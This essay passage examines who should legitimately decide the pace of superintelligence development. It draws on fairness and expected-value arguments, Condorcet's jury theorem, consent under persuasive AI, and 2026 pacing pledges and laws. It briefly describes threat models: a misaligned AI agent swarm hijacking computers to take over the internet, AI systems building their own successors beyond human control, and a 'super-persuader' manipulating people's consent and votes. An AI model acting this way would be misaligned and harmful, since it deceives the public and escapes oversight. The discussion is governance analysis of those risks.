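They might still accept the result if the procedure treated them fairly. In *A matter of principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) defend a similar view about the values that developers give to AI systems. They reject the common proposals that an AI should follow its users' intentions, or be helpful, honest and harmless, because neither requires justifying the system's behaviour to everyone it affects. They argue that where people disagree about values, the right principles are those that a fair process produces. On this view, the Cautious could lose and have no complaint if the others had heard their claims and weighed them on the same terms as everyone else's.

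Goldstein and Salib instead judge institutions by how much value they are likely to produce. They imagine a small group with good morals that could seize power, end democracy and steer society indefinitely. This has a 20 percent chance of working, and if it worked, the future would be worth 50 percent of the best possible. Keeping markets and democracy would be certain to produce 45 percent. The expected values are 10 and 45 percent, so Goldstein and Salib favour democracy.

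With the same figures, however, seizing power would count as the better option if it had more than a 90 percent chance of working. Someone who cares about fair treatment would still object, because the people who lost their vote never agreed to lose it. The two accounts conflict less often in practice, since a group planning a coup for everyone's good has probably overestimated its chances.

### Seven standards

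Both accounts support much the same practical standards, though for different reasons. Across the literature, writers propose that:

- everyone whom the decision puts at risk should have some way to be heard, in person or through a representative
- those who decide should publish reasons that people with other values can assess
- people who consent should know what they are agreeing to, and nobody should have manipulated them
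- someone the decision-makers cannot dismiss should check whether they keep their promises
- those who lose should be able to contest the result before a body with the power to change it
- steps that nobody can undo should need more than a simple majority
- every arrangement should have a date on which people review it.

Besides being more cautious, requiring more than two-thirds of voters to support a change prevents cycles among three options. In such a cycle, more than two-thirds would prefer Race to Treaty, more than two-thirds Treaty to Joint project, and more than two-thirds Joint project to Race. Since fewer than a third of voters would lack any one of these preferences, at least one voter would have to hold all three, which is impossible for someone with consistent preferences.

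In the example, each majority in the cycle is exactly two-thirds, so none would be large enough. If Patchwork slowdown is what happens without a decision, only Treaty and the negotiated package (medical access and a safety veto) have enough support to replace it, because all three groups prefer them. The Cautious would block Race, and the Hurried would block the original Joint project.

Requiring a large majority favours whatever happens when nobody decides, so a high threshold is not neutral. People who want superintelligence soon can point out that deaths during a delay are irreversible too, so a society that demands a large majority for launching it should perhaps also demand one for a long ban.

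Some rules may also need protection from later majorities. Goldstein and Salib suggest several rules for a society where digital minds can vote, such as limiting their total share of the vote, excluding those that only serve a particular human, or requiring anyone who creates new digital minds to vary the minds' political views at random. They think many such rules would have to be written into a constitution.

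### Competence and speed

Bostrom and colleagues' desiderata for the decision process instead emphasize the abilities of the people in charge of the transition. They want these people to have unusual wisdom and technical understanding, and to reason from first principles, because assumptions built into present institutions may no longer hold. By wisdom they mean reliably getting the most important things at least roughly right, which includes dropping a mistaken plan. Expert advisers help only if leaders choose the right ones and understand them. A leader who cannot follow a technical argument has to treat AI as a black box and rely on accredited experts whose verdicts are cryptic and sometimes conflict.

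They also want the procedure to be fast and decisive. Historic events might follow one another so quickly that governments would need to change constitutions and impose global rules much faster than they now negotiate and ratify treaties.

The remaining standard is adaptability, since norms that work well today may fail in new conditions. For example, a life sentence may be just when a prisoner has a few decades left to live, but unjust if medicine could keep him alive for many centuries.

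Wider participation slows decisions. A dozen well-chosen experts could decide overnight, while the council Frazier proposes for choosing model constitutions would need a three-month briefing before it began work. Adaptability also conflicts with protecting rules from later majorities, because the power to revise outdated norms quickly also lets a government revise the norms that hold it to account.

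Bostrom and colleagues mention that if a society cannot decide faster, it could ease the conflict by slowing the technology down until its procedures can keep up. This reason for slowing down does not depend on any particular estimate of the danger.

They also give several possible reasons why participation matters. It brings more information into a decision, it makes the decision reflect more people's interests, and some people value it for its own sake. In a footnote they add that it may make decisions look legitimate. Superintelligence could weaken the first two reasons if it understood the evidence better than any electorate and could predict what people want without asking them.

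The argument from information has a mathematical basis in Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 60 percent chance of picking the better of two policies, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If each has only a 45 percent chance, the majority is right about 16 percent of the time, so a large electorate does worse than a single voter when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If a machine is right 99 percent of the time, voters can add almost nothing to its accuracy. Goldstein and Salib agree that this argument for democracy will probably weaken as technology improves everyone's predictions.

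Some defenders of democracy put more weight on correcting errors than on choosing the best policy in advance. On their view, voters only need to notice that things are going badly and remove the government. This argument works badly for a choice that nobody can correct. Ordinary people then have to participate before the decision, even though that is when they know least.

### Consent and persuasive machines

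Consent makes many actions acceptable that would otherwise be wrong. A surgeon may cut a patient who has agreed to an operation, and a state may station troops in a country that has invited them. Bostrom and colleagues worry that advanced AI could undermine this role of consent. They imagine a "super-persuader" so skilled in argument and rhetoric that it could talk almost any person or group into almost any position or deal, unless its targets had similarly powerful AI to help them.

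Consent serves partly as evidence that a deal is good for the person who accepts it, but a super-persuader could eliminate that evidence. Suppose half of all the deals people are offered are good for them, and people accept 80 percent of good deals and 20 percent of bad ones. An accepted deal then has an 80 percent chance of being good. If a super-persuader can get people to accept 95 percent of good and bad deals alike, that chance falls to 50 percent, the same as for a deal picked at random.

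Votes would have the same weakness. Condorcet's jury theorem requires voters to judge independently, and one AI system that talked to all of them could lead them all to make the same mistake. In the example, a firm that wanted Race could use its best model to argue for it in every household, and a majority for Race would then mainly reflect the model's persuasiveness.

Bostrom and colleagues compare people facing a super-persuader to children and to adults with cognitive impairments, whom the law already protects from exploitation. They suggest that consent might count only if the person had access to a qualified AI adviser, or only if an "AI guardian" assigned to that person had approved the deal.

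An adviser leaves the decision with the person, but may fail against a stronger system on the other side. A guardian can stop a bad deal, but also takes away an adult's right to make choices the guardian considers foolish. How well either one protects people depends on who builds it. If the company that wants the deal also supplies the adviser, it offers little protection. If only a few companies can build systems good enough to resist a super-persuader, independent advisers will be scarce.

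Governments could add older protections, such as a waiting period before consent becomes final or a ban on persuasive AI during a referendum campaign. A waiting period helps people whose enthusiasm fades but does little for those whose beliefs have really changed. A ban would be hard to enforce and would also remove honest AI explanations that many voters might find useful.

The problem affects plans that rely on AI to improve human reflection. Goldstein and Salib discuss an artificial superintelligence that thinks through moral questions for humanity and reaches conclusions most people reject. In their illiberal option, everyone must obey it, while in the liberal one it can argue in public but has no special power. They suspect that the liberal option would have little effect, because the machine might fail to convince anyone. If Bostrom and colleagues are right about persuasion, the danger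 is instead that the machine could convince nearly everyone, whether or not it was right, and that people would experience this as free debate.

### Whether markets and democracy would last

All seven standards are easier to meet in a society that already has elections, courts and a free press. Goldstein and Salib ask whether the usual arguments for such a society still hold under advanced AI, space settlement and explosive growth. They conclude that the case for markets and democracy is "largely robust", with some arguments weaker, several stronger and most unchanged.

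They argue for markets partly because people cannot put some of their knowledge into words, such as how much they would give up for a shorter journey. AI might help a central planner process information, but the planner would first have to obtain it, and people reveal much of it only by choosing among goods at different prices. Under ideal conditions, a market also reaches a result that no planner can improve for one person without harming another. Conditions are never ideal, but AI could make markets work better by reducing the cost of checking quality, detecting fraud and enforcing contracts.

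They also dispute the claim that two groups have nothing to trade when each group's satisfaction is proportional to its share of resources and no use of those resources suits both. One group could specialise in spacecraft engines and the other in turning matter into computing power. More of the universe moves permanently out of reach every year, so faster ships would give both groups more to divide.

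One argument for democracy is that its leaders need the support of many people. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 units to spend, and a public good that costs 1,000 units would be worth 5 units to each person. A ruler who needs only ten supporters will pay each of them 100 units instead. A ruler who needs 1,000 supporters can pay each only 1 unit, so the public good is the better way to keep them loyal.

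Democracy can also make promises of compensation credible. A rich elite that fears a revolt may offer to share its wealth, but the poor know it could withdraw the offer once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the offer much harder to withdraw.

The argument is weakest when a revolt is no longer possible because machines do the work and the policing. Goldstein and Salib reply that new technology may also give ordinary citizens powerful weapons, and that AI agents with goals of their own might demand a share of the wealth from their rulers. Neither reply is very reassuring. If powerful weapons were available widely enough to restrain rulers, someone might also be able to use them to destroy humanity, and AI agents who won concessions for themselves would have no obvious reason to share them with people.

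They are more convincing on lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes a single institution with uncontested economic and military power, and Goldstein and Salib point out that none has ever existed. Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights make one less likely, so the likelihood of lock-in depends on both politics and technology. But this is a reason to defend those institutions before AI becomes very powerful, and it is less reassuring for people in countries without them. Goldstein and Salib also measure welfare by how far people get what they prefer, and they admit that lock-in would be more worrying if a good life requires particular things, such as friendship or art, that people might stop wanting.

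Goldstein and Salib object to the long reflection on procedural grounds. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year becomes about 370 times larger in 200 years, and growth on this scale would transform the society that is meant to be reflecting. To prevent that, somebody would have to hold growth back, perhaps by banning space settlement and AI development. They wonder how a liberal society could do this, and suggest that such societies have already been reflecting for centuries through elections, markets and argument.

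### Decisions about the pace of AI in 2026

Several real decisions in the autumn of 2026 can be held up against these standards. In the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on Washington to support an international slowdown, as Landemore and Tang report. On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a plan with three steps:

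1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuous access to its work, much like an employee's, and lets them report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, also supported the call, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. A second Outlook India article, *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

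At the end of the month President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers: each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, has an internal team test those controls, works with an outside auditor or evaluator, and makes an independent committee of its board responsible for ensuring that problems are fixed. The White House also took steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

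In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic. He also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and to govern the pace of frontier AI more generally. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September goes much further. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, it would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology.

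| | Who decided | Who was heard | Who can check it | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | The staff who signed | Staff of AI companies | Nobody needs to, since it is a request | It binds no one |
| Evaluator pledges | The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI | People inside the two companies | Evaluators the companies admit | Either company, for itself |
| White House accord | The President and six companies | The signatories | Each company's auditor and board committee | Any signatory, by leaving |
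| US-China hotline | The two governments | The two governments | Each government, from what the other reports | Either government |
| Proposed US laws | Congress, if it passes them | American voters, through their representatives | Auditors, evaluators or a new agency, and the courts | A later Congress |

The proposed laws do best on the right to contest, because citizens could sue, lobby and vote. None of the other decisions gives outsiders a way to appeal. The voluntary measures are easy to reverse, but this is a weakness in a safeguard, since the people it restrains can abandon it when it starts to work against their interests.

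Independent checking has advanced furthest, but it still has gaps. The accord doesn't name a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard points out, so two companies could pass quite different tests. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also asks who would decide what a risk report must contain, and expects that a company determined to evade the requirement could satisfy the law with a report that revealed little. These are one commentator's judgements, but he supports the evaluators and has no obvious reason to disparage them.

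The most important gap concerns AI systems helping to build their successors, which may be the hardest step to undo. Amodei thinks this is already starting and could outrun people's ability to control it. Until a law sets limits, each company decides for itself how far to let the process go. It needs no vote to authorise that decision, and no outsider has to review it by a set date.

### The participants' defence

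The people involved answer that they cannot wait for a perfect procedure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In September he warned that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his argument that, since laws take time, companies should set standards voluntarily while governments work on legislation.

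Urgency is a good reason to act before consulting everyone, but only on what cannot wait. It easily justifies a voluntary slowdown, because a company can speed up again later. It is a weaker defence of continuing to build, because the companies themselves create much of the urgency. Amodei partly accepts this. He writes that society must have a say in how people use the technology, and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation.

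He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first, its benefits are large, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, which leaves the company as the judge of its own safety. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, quoted in Common Dreams, wants developers to stop training new frontier models immediately so that society can deliberate broadly, and he wants democratic government to set the agenda.

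Another part of the defence is competence, since staff who work with frontier systems often see dangers before anyone else, and an evaluator with access to a training run can learn things that no parliament could discover alone. But technical knowledge can establish only how large a risk is, not how much of it other people should have to bear. OpenAI has endorsed a similar division of labour. Fortune (2026) quotes its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, as saying that safety frameworks should come from democratic institutions, informed by technical expertise and "broad stakeholder input".

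The experts also have their own interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and boasts of a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown could reduce such a company's revenue or protect its lead. Outsiders can't tell what the company's motive is, so they need a way to check the decision without relying on anyone's sincerity.

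No world authority exists that could have made these decisions instead, and the two governments that matter most, the United States and China, have shown little interest in creating one. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump refused a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to exclude China from the global governance of AI. The complaint has some basis, since Amodei supports continued limits on chip exports to China.

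Companies can't be expected to obtain the world's consent, because no world authority exists to give it. They should still meet less demanding standards. Without waiting for a treaty, a company could let an outside body choose its evaluators, publish what they find, hear objections from countries without a frontier laboratory, and set a date for reviewing its own limits.
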